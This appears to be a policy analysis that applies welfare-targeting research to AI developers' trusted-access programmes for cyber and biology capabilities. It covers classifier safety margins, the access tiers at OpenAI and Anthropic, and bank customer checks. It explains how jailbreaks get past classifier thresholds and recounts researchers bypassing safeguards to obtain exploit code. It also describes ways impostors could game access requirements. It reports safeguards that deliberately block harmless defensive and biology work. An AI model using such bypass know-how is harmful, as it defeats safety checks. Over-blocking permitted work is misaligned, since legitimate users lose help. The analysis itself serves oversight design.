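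Governments have also used work requirements to deter people who could support themselves from claiming benefits, and Besley and Coate's model shows that this can save money. *Screening Out the Needy* (Cai, Kim and Leung, 2026) tested how this worked in SNAP. Adults without disabilities or dependents normally have to work, volunteer or train for 80 hours a month to receive benefits for more than three months in three years. The government suspended the rule after the 2008 recession, and states brought it back county by county.

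The requirement applied only to people under 50. Cai and colleagues therefore compared recipients aged 45 to 49 with those aged 50 to 55, both in counties that had restored the requirement and in counties in the same state that had not. The requirement reduced participation by 4.4 percentage points, or 7%, and did not increase employment or earnings. The people who left had lower incomes than those who stayed, the opposite of what the requirement was supposed to achieve.

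A likely reason is that some people could not find enough work or could not document it, which is the failure Besley and Coate warned about. SNAP's exemptions were evidently not enough to keep the poorest recipients enrolled.

### The cost of checking again

Many programmes also check people repeatedly after admitting them. Unrath (2024), in *Targeting, Screening, and Retention*, followed 16 million SNAP recipients in California between 2005 and 2023. Households had to report their income and circumstances regularly to stay enrolled. More than half of new recipients had left by the time their first full renewal was due, within a year of enrolling. Most households that left still appeared to have incomes low enough to qualify.

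However, the reports did improve targeting. In months when a report was due, households with incomes too high to qualify were three times as likely to leave the program as similar households that still qualified. Each additional $500 of earnings raised the chance of leaving by three to four percentage points. Households receiving more than $500 a month in benefits were at least 25 percentage points less likely to leave than those receiving under $50.

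In 2013, California began requiring reports every six months instead of every three. The share of households that stayed in the program for at least six months rose by more than 11%, but most of the increase came from households that were probably the least short of food, so the change made targeting worse. Unrath still concluded that it was an improvement, because the burden of each round of reports on the government and recipients outweighed the benefit of better targeting.

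A developer should make the same comparison before deciding how often users must prove their standing again. Suppose it has 90,000 approved users and each renewal costs $50, including the user's and reviewer's time. Renewing every three months would cost $18 million a year, compared with $9 million for every six months. If each malicious user does $1 million of damage, renewing every three months is worthwhile only if it stops at least nine more of them a year. The added cost also counts against the monthly renewals suggested by the Kenyan voucher experiment, unless each renewal takes only a few seconds.

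Renewals are best for catching facts that change. A SNAP recipient's income may rise, or a security tester may leave the employer that vouched for them. But someone who hid their intentions when they first applied can probably hide them again at renewal. It may take less work than regular renewals to have employers report when an approved user leaves, and to recheck other users only when their behaviour changes sharply.

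### Applying compared with automatic enrolment

Even if a particular hurdle removes the wrong people, automatic enrolment may not be better. *Self-Targeting in U.S. Transfer Programs* (Rafkin, Solomon and Soltas, 2026) addresses that question by comparing recipients of eight US benefits with eligible non-recipients who had similar incomes. The recipients consumed less and had lower lifetime incomes, so the people who applied were needier than their current incomes alone would suggest.

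Recipients ranked about 15 percentiles lower in consumption than non-recipients with similar incomes, according to an excerpt in Finkelstein's lecture notes. Among people in the lowest fifth by income, those who consumed least received an average of $3,647 a year in benefits, while those in the top fifth by consumption received $557. Some of these high consumers may have had savings or expected their incomes to recover soon. A government that automatically paid everyone with a low income would not distinguish between the two groups.

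In a 2023 version of the paper, Rafkin and his co-authors estimated that these benefits gave 50% to 75% more to people with the lowest consumption or lifetime income than automatic payments with the same distribution by current income. They valued this advantage at about six cents per dollar of benefits and judged that it generally exceeded the cost of the ordeals. In the 2026 version, they raised the estimate to nine cents but concluded only that the advantage offsets the costs of taking up benefits in some programmes. The advantage of self-selection over automatic enrolment therefore seems real but fairly small.

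This result is compatible with Deshpande and Li's. Rafkin and his co-authors compared everyone who receives a benefit with everyone who qualifies but does not receive it, whereas the office closures affected only people close to giving up. Similarly, requiring an application for an access tier might usefully filter out people who don't need it, while adding a second form might mostly deter busy defenders.

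Self-selection can become a disadvantage when the checks behind it are weak. Isen, Kuka and Stuart (2026), in *Social Insurance with Imperfect Eligibility Screening*, studied the expansion of US unemployment benefits in 2020 and 2021. They identified $214 billion in potentially improper payments, mostly in an emergency programme for people who did not qualify for ordinary unemployment insurance. If federal and state governments had shared data better, they could have detected about half of these payments in advance.

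In Isen and colleagues' model, the targeting advantage of requiring applications can reverse if ineligible people pass the check. Using 2020 data, the model implies that a shift towards automatic payments would have been an improvement. This evidence is closer to the problem of misuse than most welfare evidence, although potentially improper payments include honest mistakes as well as fraud. When applying is easy and the check is weak, anyone who expects to pass has a reason to apply. A developer with such a process might do better to select users from trustworthy records and invite them.

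An AI developer that wanted to grant access automatically would first need records showing who qualifies. For *Can We Automate the Safety Net?*, Scheffler, Jurow Kleiman and Hammond interviewed 28 experts and officials. They found that agencies often could not enrol people in benefits automatically because the information they needed was in another agency's system or did not exist. One interviewee suggested that agencies could share a simple marker showing that someone qualifies, instead of a detailed file. A hospital could likewise confirm to an AI developer that an employee works in security without sharing the employee's personnel records.

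Developers could also share a single application for AI access. Cholli and Wu (2026), in *Multiple Program Participation in the Safety Net*, studied a reform that streamlined applications for three US benefits. Between 38% and 62% of the increase in people receiving several benefits came from people who had already been receiving one. A shared application might similarly help users whom one developer has already approved more than it helps those with no access.

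### Errors of prediction in practice

Where a government has no reliable income records, automatic enrolment usually depends on prediction. *A Poor Means Test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) used household surveys from nine African countries to simulate several kinds of proxy means test. The standard version was fairly good at excluding people who were not poor, but it also excluded many who were. Even with a budget large enough to end poverty if the government knew everyone's true consumption, none of the methods reduced the poverty rate by more than about a quarter. Paying everyone the same amount did almost as well, as did a simple scorecard based on household members' ages and similar traits.

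One cause is that a regression pulls its predictions towards the average. If a formula explains half the variation in consumption, households two standard deviations below average will have predictions only about one standard deviation below. The poorest families therefore look less poor than they are. A risk score for AI access could similarly understate the danger from the worst applicants, because whatever makes them unusual may be missing from the data.

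Prediction can still be useful when the alternatives are cruder. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government used mobile phone records to decide who should receive emergency cash. Researchers had trained an algorithm to recognise patterns of phone use typical of poor people in surveys. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid*, estimated that the algorithm produced 4% to 21% fewer wrongful exclusions than choosing recipients by region, but 9% to 35% more than methods that would have required a full register of households, which Togo did not have.

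AI developers have no register of trustworthy people, so their usage data may be valuable for the same reason. But Togo's programme was an emergency measure, so malicious users would probably have more time for making themselves look safe than people in Togo had for changing their phone habits to look poor.

### Who bears the burden

Some policy scholars object to any use of burdens to sort people. In *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, Herd and Moynihan (2025) describe the burdens of learning that a programme exists and how it works, complying with its demands, and coping with the emotions of dealing with officials. They argue that these burdens can keep many eligible people from getting benefits. In *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality?* (2023), they found that burdens had fallen on average in most US programmes for people on low incomes over the previous 30 years, but remained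 higher for poorer and more marginalised people.

Finkelstein's lecture notes contrast the view that benefits are an entitlement with that of economists who study the design of benefit programmes. On the entitlement view, everyone who meets the eligibility rules should be enrolled. The economists ask whether the government could help the neediest people more by spending less on others who qualify.

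They also answer the complaint that burdens deter the wrong people. As in the earlier model of access, people who give up because of a slightly higher burden lose almost nothing, while the government saves the full cost of their benefits. On this reasoning, an ordeal could be worthwhile even if it mostly deterred the poorest, provided the savings exceeded the trouble it caused everyone who stayed.

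The reply assumes that people understand what they are giving up and can meet the requirement. The first assumption looks wrong in Massachusetts, where people lost insurance worth hundreds of dollars because they did not answer a letter. When Cai and colleagues dropped the second assumption and allowed for people who could not meet SNAP's work requirement whatever they did, the estimated harm to participants rose from $1.27 to $2.19 for each dollar the government saved. So Herd and Moynihan's objection is strongest against burdens that exclude people because they are confused or cannot comply, and weaker against burdens that people can weigh and accept.

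Nobody is entitled to a model that writes exploits, so low take-up of an access tier is not wrong in itself. But the same correction applies to calculations about legitimate users. In the earlier example with 1,000 of them, a credential that cost $50 to document reduced the total value they got from access by $48,750. Suppose 100 of these users cannot get the credential, perhaps because no institution in their country issues it. They lose the full value of access, an average of $500 each, and the total loss rises to about $94,000.

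Accepting a second kind of proof would avoid much of that loss. If the 100 users could document their standing another way for $200 each, their combined loss would fall from $50,000 to $18,000. The alternative would have to be as hard to fake as the credential, or malicious applicants would use it too.

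## Access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic use prediction and self-selection one after the other. Automated safeguards first screen requests for potential harm, regardless of who sends them. People whose legitimate work repeatedly triggers these safeguards can then apply to the developer, which relaxes the safeguards for those it approves. The number of people with a reason to apply therefore depends on how many harmless requests the safeguards block.

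### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic has explained its approach most fully for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it gave a small group of defenders the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Classifiers on Fable 5 check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities). When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

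An honest user loses less from this kind of fallback than from a refusal. If Fable 5's help with a task is worth $50 to a programmer and Opus 4.8's help is worth $40, the programmer loses $10 when a request is wrongly blocked. Someone who is wrongly blocked five times a year would gain only $50 a year from approval, so even a modestly burdensome application could deter them from applying.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model's cybersecurity classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic expected this to frustrate users but wanted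 to make the model's other abilities widely available.

The margin catches harmful requests that look only slightly suspicious, and gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and harmful ones score 60 or more. If the classifier blocks everything from 55 up, a trick that lowers scores by 10 points will let through harmful requests that would have scored between 60 and 65. If it blocks everything from 40 up, the same trick lets through only harmless requests, and an attacker needs one that lowers scores by more than 20 points. Anthropic believes that the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June had unblocked only requests within the margin. A universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would make the margin useless.

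### What the published error figures leave out

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is an average over all users, like Wybitul's estimate for pathogen questions. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 sessions are security work. If the classifiers interrupted 27 of those and 20 of the other 970, they would interrupt 4.7% of all sessions but 90% of the security sessions.

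Early reports from defenders fit this pattern. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that the safeguards had rerouted routine defensive work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. One expert's account is not enough to establish how often this happened.

The classifiers affected biologists even more, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it consulted experts inside and outside the company as it rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing.

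Most of the benefit went to people with everyday health and educational questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. Fable 5 still routed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so a working virologist may have noticed no improvement. Anthropic's later announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes the 85% more narrowly, as a fall in how often harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine trigger the safeguards.

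A fall in false alarms also doesn't show whether a classifier has become more accurate. Suppose the original classifier caught 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 20% of harmless ones. Cutting wrongful blocks to 3% would be an 85% reduction. Retraining might achieve this while still catching 99% of harmful requests. But the developer could also achieve it just by raising the threshold for blocking. If scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, the classifier would then miss 10% of harmful requests instead of 1%. Anthropic checked that its retrained classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish the share it missed.

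For cybersecurity, Anthropic reported a 60% improvement with the next version of the model, Fable 5.1. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes this both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. These measures differ because some interventions are correct. Part of the fall came from Anthropic's decision to let ordinary users search for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. If, for example, 45 of every 100 earlier interventions had been for vulnerability searches, allowing those searches would have left 55, and reaching 40 would have required only a 27% reduction in the rest.

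At the end of June, Anthropic had added a classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. If the 60% figure compares Fable 5.1 with that stricter version, some of the improvement only reversed the June change. Anthropic acknowledged in its safety documentation for Fable 5.1 that the new safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. It had chosen a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cybersecurity tasks.

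None of these figures measures how many harmful requests get through. Anthropic's best evidence on that comes from people it asked to attack the safeguards. Before Fable 5's launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and did not find one, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, sometimes using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, this test used only single requests, and a real attacker can spread a task over a long conversation and try unpublished techniques.

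Classifiers also protect only the access routes on which a developer runs them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that a gap in Anthropic's safeguards had lasted 11 months. The 133 million figure is the number of unprotected exchanges, not cases of misuse, but a miss rate measured on the public product would not have covered them.

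### Applying to OpenAI's Daybreak

An individual applying for Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. The applicant must then turn on a stricter login setting with two secure sign-in methods, at least one of which must be a physical security key that meets a recognised standard. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. The applicant can start the identity check only after completing these steps, and OpenAI then reviews the application.

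This order saves OpenAI money, because the company doesn't have to check the identity of people who would not buy a key. But applicants have to spend money before they know whether they will be approved. Suppose getting a key takes $50 worth of money and time, and the applicant expects a 50% chance of approval. Applying then makes sense only if access is worth more than $100 to them, unless the key is useful for something else.

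OpenAI makes the chance of approval hard to judge. Someone who fails the identity check may not get another attempt. OpenAI tells applicants that support staff cannot override the decision or give details about the checks. OpenAI could keep the checks secret and still offer the kind of appeal that Kattwinkel and Knoepfle's model relies on. Without an appeal, a mistaken refusal may be permanent.

Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, where OpenAI cannot approve accounts under its current identity and eligibility requirements. Applicants in those regions cannot qualify by providing better evidence.

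Organisations apply through their existing OpenAI accounts. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security work, the tasks it wants help with and the accounts it will use. It then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion favours well-known security firms over a small company that only wants to protect itself. OpenAI states that buying its products does not guarantee access.

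Daybreak Red is open to approved businesses. OpenAI makes exceptions for some individuals, but individuals cannot apply. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval, and organisations must connect to it from internet addresses they have registered in advance. The address requirement probably does more to stop thieves than malicious applicants, since a stolen password will not work from elsewhere.

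At the end of November 2026, Blue reduced refusals on several earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, which required Red. An independent researcher could buy a key, pass the identity check and still face the standard safeguards on the newest models. This makes Blue less useful, so fewer legitimate users will accept its conditions.

Approved users can lose access. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to get a hardware key, and anyone who removes their only key has to repeat the identity check. OpenAI also found a fault in its verification process and removed the affected Blue accounts. It apologised and invited their owners to reapply under the current rules, but did not guarantee that they would get access back. It did not publish how many people this affected or whether any had misused the model.

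After approval, someone still has to switch the access on. An administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects, and users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex have to turn on a setting that is off by default. Anthropic has a similar step for most of its business products. This step stops an organisation from giving risky capabilities to employees who don't need them. But some approved defenders may never complete it, as happened with health insurance in Massachusetts, and others may see a refusal and wrongly conclude that their approval is useless.

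### Applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme has had three tiers since October 2026. Before that, everyone it approved got the same access.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
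| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Proof of security or testing work | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the tier below blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Defense Access requires little of a legitimate security team. The organisation must prove that it exists, describe its work and confirm that it has certain protections, such as a second login step. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require a login method that resists phishing, in which a fake website captures a password or code. It will no longer allow long-lived access keys, the strings of characters that let a program use the model. An attacker who steals such a key can use the model as the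 approved customer, so this change mainly protects accounts that Anthropic has already approved.

Red Team Access requires different evidence from different kinds of applicant. A company's own testing team must show that the company runs a serious security programme, for example with a current ISO 27001 security certificate. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

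To qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access, a testing firm needs only one strong credential, such as accreditation by CREST or a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without such a credential can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has public information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work for a client. Having several options makes it easier for honest firms to qualify, but it also lets an attacker choose the easiest one. Someone skilled enough to misuse the programme could register a company and earn a CVE credit by finding and reporting a minor flaw. Anthropic can still refuse such a company, because meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval.

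The limit on users deals with a different risk, which is that approving an organisation admits everyone it chooses to add. Suppose 0.05% of employees would misuse the model, the same base rate as in the earlier example. The chance that an organisation has at least one such person is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)<sup>*n*</sup>

where *n* is the number of users. That is about 1% for 25 users, 4% for 75 and 22% for 500. The calculation treats employees as independent of one another, and background checks should lower the rate. The limit can also exclude legitimate users, because a bank with 100 testers has to leave 25 of them out. If an organisation goes over its limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within it.

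Applicants for an upper tier who already qualify for a lower one get the lower one while they wait. This is useful because, according to Anthropic, high demand is making Red Team reviews take longer than the two-week target.

Anyone Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days. This is more forgiving than OpenAI's process, but it gives impostors repeated chances. If a false application had a 10% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, an impostor would have a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. In practice, reviewers should become more suspicious of someone who keeps applying, if they recognise the applicant.

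### What the requirements cost an attacker

The table below sorts the main requirements into the kinds introduced earlier. The last column is a judgement based on what applicants must do to meet each requirement, because neither company's rules include evidence of how malicious applicants respond.

| Requirement | Kind | Does it cost a malicious user more? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid plan | Price | No |
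| Hardware security key (OpenAI, individuals) | Price | Not when applying, but it makes an approved account harder to steal |
| Identity check | Verification | Yes, if they fear being traced; less so if they can use someone else's identity |
| Waiting for a decision | Ordeal | No; a freelancer with a short contract may lose more |
| Business registered for a year (Anthropic, small firms) | Credential | Slightly; they can plan ahead or buy an existing company |
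| CVE credit or testing certificate (Anthropic, upper tiers) | Credential | Little if they are skilled, a lot if they are not |
| ISO 27001 certificate (Anthropic, in-house teams) | Credential | Yes; they would need a working organisation that passes an audit |
| Confirmation that tests are authorised (Anthropic) | Verification, if anyone checks it | Only if anyone checks it |
| Storage of users' conversations | Prediction, by allowing monitoring | Yes; it preserves evidence of what they did |
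| Regional limits (OpenAI) | Prediction | Unclear; they may be able to apply through someone elsewhere |

The requirements that are hardest for attackers to meet, relative to honest testers, involve giving up something attackers want to keep, such as anonymity, or having something they can't easily build, such as an audited company. Certificates and CVE credits work best against opportunists. A skilled criminal may already have the knowledge these are meant to prove, and could then earn a certificate about as easily as an honest tester.

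Price has almost no effect on who gets access. Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at release, even though only approved organisations could use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the later restricted model starts at $8 per million input tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes.

Data retention is probably the most useful condition that people overlook. Anthropic requires it for everyone in the programme by default, though exempt organisations can avoid it for internal use. The requirement puts off some honest people, such as the techtipsy engineer, and some firms have legal or contractual reasons to refuse it. Anthropic has been developing a system in which large customers keep the data on storage they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. This removes much of the burden on an honest bank, but it could weaken the deterrent if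 a malicious user controls the storage or does the reviewing.

### People excluded by rule

Both programmes confine independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and volunteer maintainers to the lower tier whatever evidence of legitimacy they offer, apart from a few exceptions at OpenAI. Many of them do the same work as employees of a testing firm. The developers' caution is understandable, because an organisation can supervise its testers, check their backgrounds and answer for what they do. But a rule based on membership of an organisation treats an independent researcher with a long public record the same as one with none.

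Anthropic accepts only a physical government document from individuals, which excludes people who have no photo ID or have only a photocopy to hand. OpenAI requires individuals to use its stricter login setting, which is unavailable on accounts that a large company manages. An employee with such an account has to either persuade the company to apply or open a personal account.

New and very small firms also lose out. A consultancy with one tester cannot meet Anthropic's requirement for two certified testers, and one that opened six months ago has not been registered for long enough. Either could still qualify with a recent CVE credit in the firm's own name, but testers who mainly check whether clients have fixed known flaws, rather than search for new ones, may never earn a credit.

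If a company hires an outside testing firm, the firm itself must apply to Anthropic for access. The firm needs separate approval for each service it offers, and approval for its internal work does not cover work for clients. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak users from passing access on to their customers, and refers firms that want to do this to a partner programme. These rules make it harder for an approved firm to resell access.

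### The June 2026 suspension and the US government's role

An access rule can also exclude everyone if it depends on a fact the developer cannot check. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for all users.

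The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If these findings are correct, blocking Fable 5 denied attackers very little, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

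Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

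Checking more identities beforehand might not have prevented the suspension. A payment card or internet address roughly indicates where a user is, but not their citizenship, since many foreign citizens live in the United States and many Americans live abroad. A driving licence usually proves identity but not citizenship. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to collect passports or similar documents from its ordinary customers before the order arrived. That would have burdened all of them to prepare for an unlikely event, and nationality is a poor predictor of whether someone will misuse a model.

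The order also continued to affect ordinary programmers after the suspension ended, because the classifier that helped to end it flagged more of their harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic's evidence, the gap that the classifier closed had exposed only routine defensive abilities.

Since then, the US government has been directly involved in deciding who gets the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the government, and is working with it to decide how widely to offer Mythos models. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only certain US organisations could use it. Officials may know things about an applicant that a company cannot find out, such as links to a foreign intelligence service. They may also favour domestic applicants for reasons unrelated to misuse, even though hospitals abroad, for example, need to find the flaws in their systems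 as much as American ones do.

### Giving defenders results instead of the model

Anthropic first shared its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026. The project gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that protect widely used software, and did not depend on open applications. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the aim was to give them time to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. According to CSO, Anthropic announced in early June that it was expanding Mythos access to 150 organisations.

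Choosing organisations in this way avoids many of the problems with applications, because nobody has to fill in a form in the hope of passing and impostors cannot put themselves forward. It works well when a few organisations protect widely used software. But the developer can choose only organisations it has already heard of, and it would be slow to reach the many thousands of smaller companies that also have systems to defend.

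In August, Anthropic began offering more defenders the results of Mythos 5 without access to the model itself. Its Claude Security product uses the model to scan a customer's code, then returns flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person has to approve each fix. Security companies can also build Mythos 5 into their own products, whose customers receive patches or alerts but cannot ask the model to write an exploit.

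This removes something attackers need and leaves most of what defenders want, but what remains can still help attackers. A list of flaws is useful to anyone who has the code, and a patch reveals where the flaw was. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, so the risk of misuse depends largely on whether someone can scan stolen code or a widely used open-source library. An attacker who did would still have to write the exploit, perhaps with an open-weight model.

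The same announcement included $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. These credits could offset some of the disadvantages access gates create for volunteers. A maintainer who doesn't want to show a passport might still benefit if a funded organisation scans their library and sends the fixes.

### Access for biologists

Both companies are more cautious with biology than with cybersecurity, and their biology programmes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's restricted biology models include GPT-Rosalind, which is built for life-sciences research. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, be affiliated with an organisation and have authority to apply on its behalf. Their research must also fit the organisation's mission, and they must be willing to provide more documents if asked.

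It is sensible to check whether a project fits the institution proposing it. A marketing company that asks about viral toxins has much more to explain than a cancer centre that wants to design proteins. An outsider would have to invent a plausible laboratory or get a post at a real one, so the check should be much harder for an impostor to pass than for a genuine scientist. It does little to stop a genuine scientist with bad intentions.

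OpenAI's separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their governance and their biosafety and security controls. It accepts that its standard safeguards can hinder researchers with beneficial aims. An independent biologist, or a small laboratory without such an agreement, cannot use the programme to get past those safeguards.

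Anthropic took longer to open its biology programme. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it planned to give a small number of researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. By the release of Mythos 5.1, it had replaced that plan with the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals safeguards designed for research and development work while keeping other protections in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government, which also helped enrol the first participants. Life-science researchers can now apply through the programme for access to Mythos 5.2. A security team that has passed the Cyber Verification Program gets no extra biology access and would have to apply separately.

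In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions for a year. The subsidy made the tools more affordable but did not lift the safeguards on them. Until scientists in biology and chemistry could join an access programme, they still had to rely on Opus models for the dual-use parts of their research, because the classifiers would not let Fable 5 answer.

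Five cases from September show why Anthropic was reluctant to rely on professional standing alone. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described scientists who had used Claude for worrying biological research that Anthropic then blocked. Some of them might have passed a check of their qualifications. These are only the cases Anthropic found and chose to describe. They cannot be used to calculate a rate, because it is unknown how many cases Anthropic missed or how many scientists used Claude for similar work.

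Anthropic was cautious partly because it judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. If that is right, the restricted model's advantage over the alternatives is larger in biology than in the cybersecurity tasks from the Amazon report, so keeping out a malicious user prevents more harm. But each month that a medical researcher has to use a weaker model may delay a treatment, which would harm patients who are not themselves applying for access.

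### Admission, refusal and misuse rates

Both companies' guidance for applicants omits the number of applications, the share approved and the reasons for refusals. It also omits how many people abandon an application, how many are approved but never activate their access, and how often approved users misuse the models. Nobody outside the companies can therefore fill in a table of errors like the one at the beginning for either programme.

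The other details are only weak evidence. The AppSec Santa researcher was approved quickly, but that is a single case from before the current tiers existed. The long waits for Red Team Access suggest that demand exceeds reviewers' capacity, but they don't show how many of the waiting applicants are suitable.

A developer that approved nearly every applicant might have a lax review, or its published requirements might already have discouraged unsuitable people from applying. To find out which, it would have to follow up some of the people it refused and some who never finished applying.

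The companies could measure mistaken refusals now by having a second team check a random sample of refused applicants more thoroughly. The rate of misuse among approved users is much harder to measure, even with stored conversations to search, because a competent attacker will try to make an attack look like an authorised test. A published count of suspended accounts would therefore be a minimum estimate of misuse, and an increase could mean either more misuse or better detection.

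## Customer checks in banking, DNA synthesis and biological AI tools

Banks have long had to deal with criminals who lie to open accounts, a kind of adversary that welfare offices seldom meet. Their main tool is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which the bank checks who a customer is, and sometimes why they want a service, before providing it. Companies that make DNA to order also check their customers, and biosecurity researchers have drawn on both industries to design access gates for biological AI tools.

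### How a bank checks a customer

In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws require banks to help the government detect money laundering. Suppose a company applies for an account and says it runs a bakery. The bank then takes five steps:

1. It verifies the identity of the person applying and checks that they are not under sanctions.
2. It finds out who owns the company. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), guidance from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, tells banks to do this when a company opens a new account, although a relief order now allows exceptions.
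3. It learns enough about the business to give it a risk profile, as FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, requires.
4. It monitors the account for payments that don't fit the profile, such as $200,000 from abroad.
5. If staff look into such a payment and still find it suspicious, they report it to FinCEN.

The first two steps are verification. The third and fourth are predictive screening, and the fourth continues for as long as the customer has the account. Banks also have to report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they suspect anything.

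### How many reports lead anywhere

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017, these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that recorded law enforcement follow-ups, the median rate was 4% of reports. If that rate held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to a follow-up.

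The banks' risk scores were not much better at picking out criminals, which is another example of the base-rate problem. Of 2.36 million customers whom the banks had classed as high risk, about 6% were the subject of a report and 0.3% were the subject of a police inquiry.

The institute wants lighter rules, and its measure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can read them without contacting the bank. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's database that year. Of the criminal investigations the IRS opened, 11.7% started from a report of some kind, but 88.6% had a main suspect who was the subject of one.

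Critics and supporters of the law draw opposite conclusions from such figures. Writing for the Cato Institute, which opposes the law, Anthony (2026) argues in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* that reports mostly help after the police already suspect someone. The 275 is an estimate of the tax authority's investigations that began with a suspicious activity report. Including those that began with any other type of report would raise it to about 308. By contrast, a survey in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) by the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that over 72% of staff at six law enforcement agencies had used the reports. They most often found them useful for identifying new suspects or expanding an existing investigation.

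Both readings suggest that a developer's records of what users did would be more useful for investigating a known incident than for finding a malicious user.

The checks are also expensive, particularly for small institutions. Among 11 banks that GAO examined, compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and under 1% at each of the three largest. Verifying identities made up 29% of the compliance costs and reporting another 28%. The Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024) put the work involved in a report at 21.4 hours, while FinCEN, the banks' regulator, estimated just under two.

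### Whether banks tell risky customers apart

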